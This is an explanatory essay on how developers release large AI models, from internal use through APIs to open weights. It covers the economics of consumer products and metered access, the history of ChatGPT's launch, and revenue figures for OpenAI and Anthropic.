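# Release strategies for large AI models: consumer products and technical releases

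## What it means to release an AI model

A release strategy is a developer's decision about who may use an AI model it has trained, in what form, and on what terms. Strategies in 2026 vary widely. OpenAI offers its models to the public through ChatGPT, an assistant that runs in a browser or on a phone. The Chinese developer DeepSeek posts its model files online for anyone to download. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to release its Mythos model to the public. According to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, Anthropic feared Mythos would make it trivial for attackers to find and exploit software flaws.

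Most of the debate about releasing AI models concerns two broad options. A consumer product is a finished assistant or app for the general public, built on the model. A technical release makes the model itself available to people who build with it, who either send it requests over a network or download it. Developers often do both and change strategy from one model to the next, so it makes more sense to describe releases as open or closed than companies. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, published it nine months later, kept GPT-3 closed in 2020, and released gpt-oss for download in 2025. Meta released its Muse Spark Open model for download in October 2026 while keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Of the 96 models that RedMonk was tracking in September 2026, 51% were open "in some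 fashion", which is a broad category.

### Model, system and product

A large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The largest current models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. To use a model, someone has to load the file onto suitable chips and feed it text, and the model then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and developers count and bill model use in tokens.

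ChatGPT combines a model's weights with standing instructions that the user never sees, filters that screen questions and answers, tools such as web search, and a memory of earlier conversations. Together, these make a system. Adding accounts, prices and a sign-up page turns the system into a product.

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line between model and system. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it counts as a system. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) start from that distinction in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. They describe three layers, with chips and supporting software at the bottom, the model's data, code and weights in the middle, and the product on top. The product layer holds the hidden instructions, the interface and the telemetry (automatic records of use). They also see safety measures more as an attribute of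 the system than as a feature of the model.

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training are part of the weights. The filters and usage records remain on the developer's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights has to build a new system around them or run the model without one, so the same model can behave quite differently depending on where it runs.

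### The channels, from closed to open

A release channel is the form in which people outside the developer can use a model. Most later work on the subject starts from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which examines systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 and proposes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. More open release makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and study, but makes its risks harder for the developer to control.

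At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model, sometimes for months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, as its president Greg Brockman recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

Under limited access, the developer admits only organisations it has selected or vetted. Solaiman treats this gating as separate from the choice of where the model runs, since a developer can gate access to its own servers or to a download. Gating a download is unreliable because anyone who has the file can pass it on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

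A consumer app gives the general public access to a model through an interface that the developer designs and controls. Users can type messages and read the replies, but can do little else with the model. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best-known example.

An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers, usually for a fee per token. The customer writes its own instructions and puts the answers into its own product, so people may use a model without knowing who developed it. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's examples, and keep the altered model on their own servers. A model is in general availability when any customer can use it under the developer's terms, through an app or an API.

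When a developer provides a model's weights for download, anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer, train it further and share the result. The model has open weights if anyone may download the file, although its licence may still restrict its use. Companies often call such models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, consider this label wrong for most of them because their releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the weights.

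*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, met Solaiman's standard for full openness by releasing its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models and the dataset behind them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a later survey of the science by an international group of experts, refines this scheme into seven levels. It adds fine-tuning through an API, and it separates releases of weights, data and code that carry licence restrictions from those that carry none. It no longer lists staged release as a level, which seems right, since staging describes when a model is released, not how people can access it. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and each size was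 a download.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes a more substantial correction to Solaiman's own gradient. It argues that the gradient shows only what a developer has made available, which people may still be unable to use. The paper considers resources (whether people can afford the hardware), usability (whether they need to program) and utility (whether the model works in their language). Anyone with an internet connection could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it, even in compressed form, took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000. Closed models with good chat interfaces reached far more people.

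The table puts the same four questions to each channel.

| Channel | Can the developer see the use? | Can it withdraw the model? | Can it charge? | Can it stop others changing the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Yes | Yes | No outside customers | Yes |
| Limited access | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes, if it hosts the model | Yes, by contract | Yes, if it hosts the model |
| Consumer app | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually by subscription | Yes |
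| API | Requests and answers, but little of what customers do with them | Yes | Yes, usually by the token | Yes, and it can sell fine-tuning on its own servers |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | For its own hosted version; for copies, only if the licence provides for it | No |
| Full openness | No | No | For its own hosted version only | No, and others can retrain the model from its data and code |

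A host that offers a model through an API can still monitor use, limit its rate, cut off a customer, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down after release, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). It can do none of this for a copy that someone has downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which stops casual users, but copies elsewhere survive. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can never close an open model.

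*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five distinctive properties of downloadable models, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, easier customisation, local use, and the developer's inability to rescind access or to monitor use. A model that nobody else can monitor or switch off may appeal to a hospital with confidential records, but also to a criminal.

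### Who pays for the answers

Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing each time someone uses it. A language model costs more because the chips have to work through a large set of weights for every token. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token it writes. A 400-token answer, around 300 words, therefore takes roughly six trillion multiplications, not counting those needed to read the question.

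Whoever runs a model pays for the chip time and electricity that each answer uses. When the developer hosts it, that includes answers to people who use it for free. According to the company's prospectus, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. The outlet estimates that free access cost up to $640 million more. Most of the company's computing bill went on training, research and internal use of Claude, so even an unreleased model is expensive to run.

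Developers base their prices on their costs. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, and individuals can take a fixed monthly subscription, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. A subscription is simpler to sell, but the developer has to cover the cost of its heaviest users.

When other people run a model from its released weights, they buy or rent the chips, so additional use costs the developer nothing. The developer has still paid for the training, and it does not automatically receive a share of what others earn from the model.

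### One model through three channels

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). The company runs a chat website and a phone app, sells the model through its API, and offers the weights for download. By December the model was handling large-scale user traffic on DeepSeek's own service, according to *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

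A student can paste an essay into DeepSeek's app and ask for criticism without any programming or special hardware. She uses the system as DeepSeek built it, and if the company changes the model, her assistant changes too.

A software firm that wants to sort customer complaints would start with the API. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists off-peak prices of $0.15 per million fresh input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, with both doubling at peak hours. Sorting 10,000 messages, each with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, would cost $3.30 off-peak and $6.60 at peak.

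The firm doesn't have to buy from DeepSeek. The model's weights are under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, so other companies can sell the same model. MWS Cloud, in Russia, runs it on its own servers and charges about 2,500 roubles for the same job, according to CNews' *В GPT Model Hub от MWS Cloud стала доступна DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). MWS pays for the computing and receives the customer's payment, and the requests stay on its machines.

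The firm could also host the model itself, which takes more work than downloading it. DeepSeek has published code for serving the model on Huawei chips, but a full online service still needs a caching system, staged deployment and load balancing, according to 聯合新聞網. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek invites anyone planning a deployment on 2,000 chips to get in touch.

For researchers, the weights are the most important part of a release. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model partly by whether researchers can obtain the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, for any input. The paper argues that closed models create problems for reliable inference that the extra information companies supply does not generally fix. Researchers who have the weights can also retrain the model or repeat an experiment years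 later on exactly the same copy.

A fixed copy of a model helps users when the provider changes its API. From 04:00 UTC on 14 September 2026, DeepSeek sent every API request for its older V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash instead. An experiment that called V4-Pro on the 13th and again on the 15th would have tested two different models under one name. DeepSeek had published a preview version of V4-Pro under the MIT licence that April, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reported, so anyone with a copy of that version can keep running it.

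Researchers still face two limits. The Decoder found that DeepSeek's technical paper on the V4 models named no specific training datasets, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a test problem or seen it before. The second limit is hardware. The 552 billion weights of V4.1-Flash take up roughly 550 gigabytes in the 8-bit form listed on DeepSeek's download page. Solaiman and colleagues allow about a fifth more memory for running a model, which brings the requirement to five Nvidia H200 chips. At the prices they give for early 2025, the chips would cost $160,000 before the server, so most academics would rent.

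### Announcing a model and releasing it

The table omits benchmarks and demonstrations because neither gives anyone access to a model. A benchmark-led strategy presents a model mainly through its scores on standard tests, while a demonstration-led strategy relies on a striking feat, such as winning a game or proving a theorem. Developers can use either with any release channel or with none. Google publicly announced its image generator Imagen, but Solaiman classes it as fully closed and warns that developers can cherry-pick what they show of such systems. DeepSeek put benchmark charts near the top of its V4.1-Flash announcement and made the model available through its API and as a download at the same time. TechCentral.ie reports that Meta has presented Muse Wonder as a frontier model without publishing any performance data.

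The line between model and product is harder to draw, and it moves as models improve. Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that for the past two years, an AI had needed a connector written for each piece of software it worked with. OpenAI's new model, Astra, could use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse as a person does, an ability he called "almost this universal connector". The model could now do work that had previously required a separate part of the product. He said companies would still need guardrails and ways to track what the model did, and he expected the product to keep developing around it. Asked whether Astra was a model release or a product release, Brockman conceded that "These things do blur together" before calling it "first and foremost a model release". OpenAI sells both models and products, so it loses little by leaving the distinction unclear.

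## The case for putting a consumer product first

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been readier than Brockman to choose between a product and a model. In March 2025 Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, asked him which would be worth more in five years: a site with a billion daily users that did not have to pay to attract them, or the best model available. "The 1-billion user site I think," Altman replied in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. OpenAI already ran one of the most popular apps in the world, so the answer suited the company. The argument behind it goes roughly like this:

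1. What a model can do matters through what people do with it. A model that could sort out a family's budget helps nobody if no family asks.
2. Most people will never write a program that calls an API, let alone run a model from its weights.
3. A developer that wants its model to matter therefore has to build the thing people use, or hope that somebody else does.
4. Once people have the habit of using one assistant, they tend to stay with it and show it to others. That advantage lasts longer than a lead in model quality, which rivals can close.

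OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls on the world to track the "capability overhang", which it defines as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. It reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power", meaning computing, as the typical user. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), by the head of OpenAI's programme for governments, reports that among the 70 or so countries that use ChatGPT most, some use three times as much of this computing per person as others. Money does not explain all of the difference, since Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of agentic tools, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

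These figures come from OpenAI's own records, and they measure computing, which is only a loose proxy for value. Someone who wants a recipe needs very little computing and may get exactly what they wanted. The figures also cover only people who already use ChatGPT. If a sevenfold gap exists among them, giving people a consumer product does not close the overhang by itself. The product also has to lead them towards harder tasks, which is much more difficult than getting them to sign up.

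For the fourth step, Altman compares AI to the transistor, the tiny switch that computer chips are built from. He expects AI to be cheap and plentiful, to spread into everything, and not to set one company apart from another. People choose a phone without asking who made its transistors, and on this view they will choose an assistant in much the same way. But the comparison doesn't only favour consumer products. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that sells nothing to the public, became one of the most valuable companies in the world by making better transistors than its rivals could.

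Altman ranked a billion users above the best model, but he did not argue that a developer could neglect the model. He told Thompson that most models would become interchangeable "except the very, very leading edge", and he named the best research and the cheapest computing as lasting advantages alongside a giant internet company.

Altman also described how the habit might form. He wants people to have a personal AI that gets to know them over the years and that they can use to sign in to other companies' services. Seven months later, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said most people would want a single AI service across their whole lives. An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and past questions is harder to leave than a search engine, because a rival with a better model would still lack that information.

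### How OpenAI came to launch ChatGPT

OpenAI did not begin with any of this reasoning. At an investors' event recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), Altman said the company had published the weights of GPT-2 "and not that much had happened". By the time it had GPT-3, it needed far more money to train a successor, but its staff couldn't work out what product to make. In mid-2020 they put GPT-3 behind an API and hoped somebody else would find something to build.

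Some startup founders were excited about GPT-3, but almost everyone else ignored it. The only real businesses Altman could remember anyone building on it sold copywriting, or marketing text. By the time of GPT-3.5, its improved successor, he thought there were perhaps eight viable categories.

OpenAI noticed how people were using the Playground, a web page where developers could try out GPT-3 before writing any code. They kept holding conversations with the model, even though it was "terrible at chat", in Altman's words. OpenAI had considered making a chatbot before it had an API, but had thought the models too weak.

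John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led the work on ChatGPT, described its technical development to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024. His team had built a system that answered questions using a web browser, and found that people always wanted to ask a follow-up. They decided to make the next version conversational, and spent most of 2022 building it on GPT-3.5. In August OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which was so much better that "people forgot about chat for a little while," Schulman said.

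At that point, OpenAI planned to launch a chatbot with GPT-4. Altman came to think that releasing a much stronger model and a chat interface on the same day would be too much of a shock, close to a machine passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. He proposed releasing the chat interface first, with GPT-3.5. Most of his colleagues had grown used to GPT-4 and expected the public to be unimpressed. Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted to go ahead so that OpenAI could test its servers under real use before GPT-4 arrived.

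The early signs were poor. Brockman recalled that OpenAI had to pay about 200 testers to use ChatGPT before its release. Schulman told UC Berkeley's Kara Manke in 2023 that a group of 30 or 40 friends and family "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Liam Fedus, another researcher, remembered the private test more favorably and said it had given the team confidence. Some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023).

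OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million users within five days. Each day's surge broke the servers, and even the login system became a bottleneck. Usage fell each night, and people inside the company concluded that the craze was over, but the next day's peak was higher. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the podcast BG2Pod that the company had made it free because it was a demonstration they meant to wind down after a month. OpenAI introduced paid subscriptions when it could no longer serve everyone, as a polite way of limiting demand.

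The launch can't count as a successful test of a consumer strategy, because OpenAI didn't have one. Altman agreed with Thompson that nobody at the company had expected it to become a giant consumer business. He and his colleagues worked out the argument for putting a product first after seeing one succeed.

### What the launch proves

The best evidence for the argument comes from Heaven's (2023) interviews with the people who built ChatGPT, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks "don't actually differ substantially" from those of the earlier models, but that it was more accessible and usable. Engineers usually have good reason to present a hit as a technical breakthrough,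 so it is fairly convincing when they say it wasn't one.

If the model's abilities hardly changed while its number of users grew rapidly, something other than ability caused the growth. But OpenAI changed several things at once. It added a chat window, trained the model differently, made it free and opened it to the general public, at a time when no large rival had done the same. Leike said of the reasons it went viral, "we don't understand. We don't know."

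The chat interface probably accounted for much of ChatGPT's appeal. The Playground conversations show that people wanted to talk to a model even when it was bad at conversation. Schulman told Patel that if someone had put a chat wrapper on an instruction-following model that OpenAI released a little before ChatGPT, they would have come "decently close". That model was good at poetry but worse at getting facts right and at recognising its limits. His estimate is a guess, since nobody ran the experiment, but he was the person best placed to make it.

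The remaining difference came from post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. At launch, OpenAI (2022) explained that its trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies from the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. It trained ChatGPT over several rounds to write replies that score well. OpenAI gave the example of a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. Its older InstructGPT model replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered as if he had come.

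Choosing a chat format improved the training as well as the interface. Schulman explained that the older task, completing a text in a helpful way, had confused both the model and the people who labelled its answers. Everyone has some idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so the labellers' judgements became more consistent, and so did the model. A developer that designs the product first may therefore end up with a better model, at least on qualities that the benchmarks of 2022 did not capture. Schulman's account is good evidence for this, but only in one case.

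The effect of price is harder to judge, because ChatGPT was free while the API charged by the token, and nobody compared a free version with a paid one at the launch. The 200 testers' response at least shows that free access, or even payment, does not by itself create enthusiasm. The testers lacked other users to learn from. Schulman credited part of ChatGPT's success to people showing one another how to use it and picking up ideas from what others did, and he remembered his Twitter feed filling with screenshots. A free product allows this sharing to happen on a large scale. Because a small private test lacks it, such a test may badly underestimate demand, which is a reason to launch early if failure would do little harm.

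Two other systems from the same period help show how much depended on circumstances. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released a free public demonstration of a model called Galactica. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) describes it as a family of six models, with between 125 million and 120 billion weights, for scientific work such as summarising papers and annotating proteins. It produced convincing nonsense, people mocked it, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. The team kept the models available to researchers, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

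Galactica showed that a free public demonstration of a large language model was not enough to succeed in November 2022. OpenAI admitted in its launch post that ChatGPT also "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Part of the difference in outcome must lie in what the two companies invited people to do. Accuracy matters to a scientist who wants a summary of the literature, but not to someone who wants a poem about their cat. Meta's decision to withdraw Galactica also matters, because it came so fast that nobody knows whether the model would have kept any users. Researchers who still had the model could tolerate errors that had embarrassed Meta in public, which suggests that a consumer product needs either higher reliability than a technical release or a more forgiving use.

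Google kept its conversational model, LaMDA, in a test environment. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move conservatively because of the "reputational risk". Gizmodo reported that they feared a chatbot's mistakes would damage trust in Google's other products. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had also built a chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback and internet access, but chose not to release it.

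Three years later Google's cofounder Sergey Brin took a harsher view, saying that Google had been "too scared to bring it to people" because chatbots say dumb things, and that "OpenAI ran with it". Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* also quotes him as saying that Google had invested too little in AI. LaMDA may not have been as good as ChatGPT either. Judging from the examples Google published, Schulman thought its chatbots were mainly for fun, with the model playing a character, and not much use for a task like tidying up code.

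Still, the comparison with Google supports a narrower version of the case. A capable model reached far more people as a free, conversational product than it had as an API, while the strongest competitors were holding back their own models. In October 2025, Altman similarly said it was a surprise that large, competent companies had "kind of misstepped" after the launch, which gave OpenAI time to build up leverage. A developer that launches a chatbot in 2026 does not get that time, so ChatGPT's success is weak evidence that a newcomer could repeat it.

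### Whether habit outlasts a better model

ChatGPT has kept growing since other companies caught up. It had more than 500 million weekly users by the time of the Sequoia event in 2025, 900 million when Turley spoke to BG2Pod, and a billion by September 2026, when Brockman said that perhaps a third of Americans used it every week. When Thompson asked, Altman preferred a site with a billion *daily* users to the best model, and OpenAI may still be some way short of that. It is also hard to tell from these totals whether people use ChatGPT out of habit or because of its quality, since OpenAI's models improved as well and many of its users presumably use other assistants too.

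In January 2025, DeepSeek posed the clearest challenge to the idea of a lasting habit. Its chat app drew enormous attention within days, and many of the people interested in it already had access to ChatGPT. Altman thought this was mainly because DeepSeek put a frontier model in its free service and let users read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which he called "sort of transfixing". OpenAI had its own reasoning model, o1, but ChatGPT's free users had not used it, and OpenAI hid the chains of thought even from those who had. Thompson pointed out that some people had tried ChatGPT once in its GPT-3.5 days and never revised their opinion.

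Altman told Thompson that the model's capability was not what made DeepSeek go viral. OpenAI has an interest in saying this about a competitor's model, but the explanation is plausible, since people who had already used o1 were less impressed. If so, the episode supports the first three steps of the argument quite well. Most people judged the state of AI by what they saw in a free app, and OpenAI's better technology did little to change their view while it was behind a paywall. The episode is evidence against the fourth step, because people still rushed to try something else even though ChatGPT had a two-year head start and hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI responded by improving the product, and Altman promised that free users would get GPT-5.

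When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users missed the older model so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back, according to *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*. People can prefer a familiar assistant to a newer one. But these users were loyal to a particular model's manner, and OpenAI nearly lost that loyalty by changing the model in the app. A company with a consumer product therefore has to be more careful with upgrades than one that sells its models on benchmark scores.

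Google and Meta can reach more consumers than OpenAI. Google can put its Gemini assistant in front of people who already use its search engine, email and Android phones, and Meta can promote its Muse agent to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Both companies had billions of users before ChatGPT existed, and neither has to persuade people to visit a new site. If reach is the main reason to put a consumer product first, the argument is strongest for companies that already have consumers, and a young laboratory has good reason to worry about them.

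The evidence on Google is mixed. It had all this reach in 2022 but gained nothing from it while it had no assistant to offer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that its recovery owed a lot to the founders' return, with Brin programming on the Gemini models and Larry Page helping to ensure that the company put enough resources into their training. In his account, the better model came first and gave the existing services something worth distributing. Hassabis runs the laboratory that makes the models, so he may be inclined to credit them.

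Altman told Thompson in October 2025 that he would bet against a winner-take-all market, even among consumers. But he thought people would carry their habits from home to work, as they do with Google search. If he is right, a popular free assistant also helps its developer sell to employers, and some of its value will appear in the business division's results.

### Can one company be both a platform and a destination?

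Thompson accepted most of the consumer argument and thought OpenAI wasn't taking it seriously enough. In March 2025 he objected to its API. He distinguishes between a platform, on which other companies build their own products, and what he calls an Aggregator, which gathers users itself so that suppliers have to come to it. Facebook tried to be both, but the move to mobile phones forced it to give up on being a platform and become a network of content and advertising, and in his view it was better off. He argued that OpenAI had an opportunity on Facebook's scale but was using engineers and computing power to maintain old versions of its API.

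Altman answered that OpenAI would be a platform like Google. People use their Google account to sign in to other sites, and he wanted them to carry their ChatGPT account, with its memory and their paid credits, to services other companies built on the API. The API would then extend the consumer product. He admitted that doing so many things at once was one of the most daunting parts of the job. A founder at the Sequoia event asked why OpenAI would keep the API for another ten years, given that most of its revenue then came from consumer subscriptions. Altman said he hoped it would all "merge into one thing" and conceded that the API was still very far from that.

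By October 2025 OpenAI was inviting other companies to put their apps inside ChatGPT, after two earlier attempts had gone less well than it hoped. Altman said that plugins "didn't work", while the customised assistants called GPTs had found a use mostly inside companies. Under the new scheme a property site such as Zillow keeps its own name, screen and user accounts within the chat. Altman said OpenAI could have taken the listings and displayed them itself, which might have been slightly better for users, but decided against it because it would be bad for the partners. His choice eases the conflict that Thompson described, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to show restraint, which it has less need to do each year as an Aggregator with a billion users.

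Thompson changed his mind in that interview. "I think I was probably wrong to complain about you having the API," he told Altman, reasoning that computing capacity would grow and OpenAI could be everywhere, though he worried that he was agreeing too readily. Capacity was still short in September 2026, when Brockman described OpenAI as "so compute bottlenecked" that it had to choose. By then the company had cancelled Sora, its video app, which had gone viral the previous autumn. Thompson had been right that the two businesses would compete for resources, but so far he has been wrong about which would lose, since OpenAI kept the API and cut a consumer product.

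### Does chat reward a smarter model?

The other objection comes from inside OpenAI, and it is more damaging because it concerns the link between the first step and the later ones. Thompson suggested to Brockman that ChatGPT's success with consumers might have been almost a negative, because it had used up a lot of chips and may have made OpenAI late to sell AI agents to businesses. Brockman granted that there was some truth in this, and went further by saying that chat as a product is "not necessarily aligned with more intelligent models". Someone who uses ChatGPT to replace a search engine may get little from a model that can do mathematical research.

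Altman had noticed the same pattern a year earlier. He told the Sequoia audience, warning that he was oversimplifying, that older people used ChatGPT in place of Google, people in their twenties and thirties used it as a life adviser, and students used it like an operating system, connecting files to it and memorizing complicated prompts. Only the students' habits make much use of the model's capability. If most of a billion people ask easy questions, a developer could have the most popular assistant and still have a large overhang of unused capability.

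Brockman replied that the billion users are "an investment", which will pay off as chat gives way to agents that act on a person's behalf. He wants ChatGPT to book tickets and haircuts as well as answer questions. Unlike older software, he argued, the AI can recognize what a user is trying to do and suggest a better way, for instance by offering to connect to their calendar. He pointed to ChatGPT Work as a first step, and to health, which he said 300 million people a week already ask about.

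This could well happen, since it is easier to show a new feature to people who open the app every week than to find them in the first place. But the reply is a forecast, and Brockman attached no date or number to it. It also depends on users changing their behaviour, which the sevenfold gap suggests most of them have been slow to do. Thompson asked whether OpenAI had tried to make them change all at once by rebuilding ChatGPT on the foundations of Codex, its coding agent. Brockman called it a problem of "change management", of helping a billion people adopt uses they haven't yet imagined.

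OpenAI has to pay for the chips needed to answer easy questions. In March 2025 Thompson doubted that most people would pay for software that makes them more productive, and urged Altman to sell advertising. Altman preferred subscriptions and said he would rather charge a lot for an automated software engineer than make "some number of dimes" from ads. Ten months later, OpenAI said that advertising supported the free version of ChatGPT.

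## The case for selling the model to developers and businesses

When an AI company charges by the token, a customer pays for every query, so the company doesn't have to cover the cost of free users. It also doesn't have to guess what its model is good for, because it can sell access through an API or a tool for professional work and let customers find the uses.

Altman described an early version of this reasoning when he told the Sequoia Capital audience about GPT-3. He had noticed at many startups that offering an API "usually works somehow on the upside". He had also noticed that making something much easier to use tends to bring a large benefit. Models were becoming hard for outsiders to run, so OpenAI would run them itself. The income would help pay for models that cost a billion dollars, which he thought were hard to justify as pure science "unless you're like a particle accelerator".

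Copywriting was the one trade that grew up around GPT-3, and Altman said it was about the only thing the model was "over the economic threshold on". A model crosses that threshold for a task when it does the work well enough, and cheaply enough, for somebody to pay. An improvement that falls short of the threshold earns nothing extra, but one that crosses it can create a new kind of business. A company that sells access to its model through an API earns a share of the revenue, even from businesses it didn't foresee.

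A developer can't leave the whole search to its customers, though, since it was OpenAI that noticed the demand for chat.

### Why harder work brings larger bills

Brockman conceded that a smarter model makes little difference in chat, for example when someone wants a recipe. Intelligence matters more to an engineer who hands over a programming task, because fixing a nearly finished job can take longer than doing it by hand. An employer can also compare the model's price with the wages it saves.

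Metered use turns that difference into revenue. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 1,000-token question with a 400-token answer costs 1.2 cents. An agent that repairs a large program for the same user has to read files, edit them, run tests and read the results. If it reads 5 million tokens and writes 200,000, the bill is $24, or 2,000 times as much. Discounts for input that the model has already processed would lower the bill, but it would still be far higher than the price of a chat.

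A flat subscription doesn't grow this way. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which had strained its computing capacity, according to the developer Schmalbach in *Anthropic is Preparing for IPO and We Should Be Worried*. Subscribers could still use these tools at API-style rates.

Anthropic has built its business around this kind of customer. Newsmax's *Anthropic Aims to Nearly Triple Revenue in 2026* (2025) reported that by October 2025 it had more than 300,000 business customers, who brought in about 80% of its revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reported that the company calls charging by consumption its "pay-for-intelligence" model in the prospectus.

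Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an agent that reads a programmer's files, changes them and runs the tests. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and by October it was earning at a rate of nearly $1 billion a year. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the rate above $2.5 billion in February 2026 and called Claude Code the biggest catalyst of the company's growth.

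Claude Code is a finished product that anyone can subscribe to, but it belongs with the API here because professionals use it for work and their spending can rise with the work they delegate. Its success complicates the idea that a developer should sell only access to its model and let others find the uses. Anthropic's customers, including coding startups such as Cursor, had already found that its models were useful for programming, and Anthropic then built its own tool for it.

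### What each channel earns

Anthropic earned about $3.8 billion from metered use and $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports, it earned $26.3 billion from metered use, or 79% of the total, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Subscription revenue therefore grew slightly faster than metered revenue, which would be unexpected if only token sales mattered. These categories describe how customers pay and match the release channels only roughly. A company on Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan, for example, pays for each employee's seat plus API rates for whatever that employee uses.

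A small number of customers account for most of the spending. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000, for a total of $26.1 billion and an average of about $2.2 million. The other 40 million or so spent an average of around $230, close to the price of a $20 monthly subscription for a year.

In April 2026, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an Associated Press interview carried by WTOP that about 95% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users "don't pay anything". By November the company was telling investors that it had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

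Some illustrative arithmetic shows how a few demanding customers can match a very large audience:

- If 5% of 900 million people pay $20 a month, they bring in $10.8 billion a year.
- A million workers who each use $43 of API service on 250 working days bring in about the same.
- So do 18,000 people who each use $2,400 a day. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used that much in October 2026, at list prices.

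The last group is the least realistic market. The model would cost $600,000 a year per person, and OpenAI's researchers do not pay list prices for their own company's model. The million workers are a more plausible market, since $43 buys fewer than two of the agent's repairs described above.

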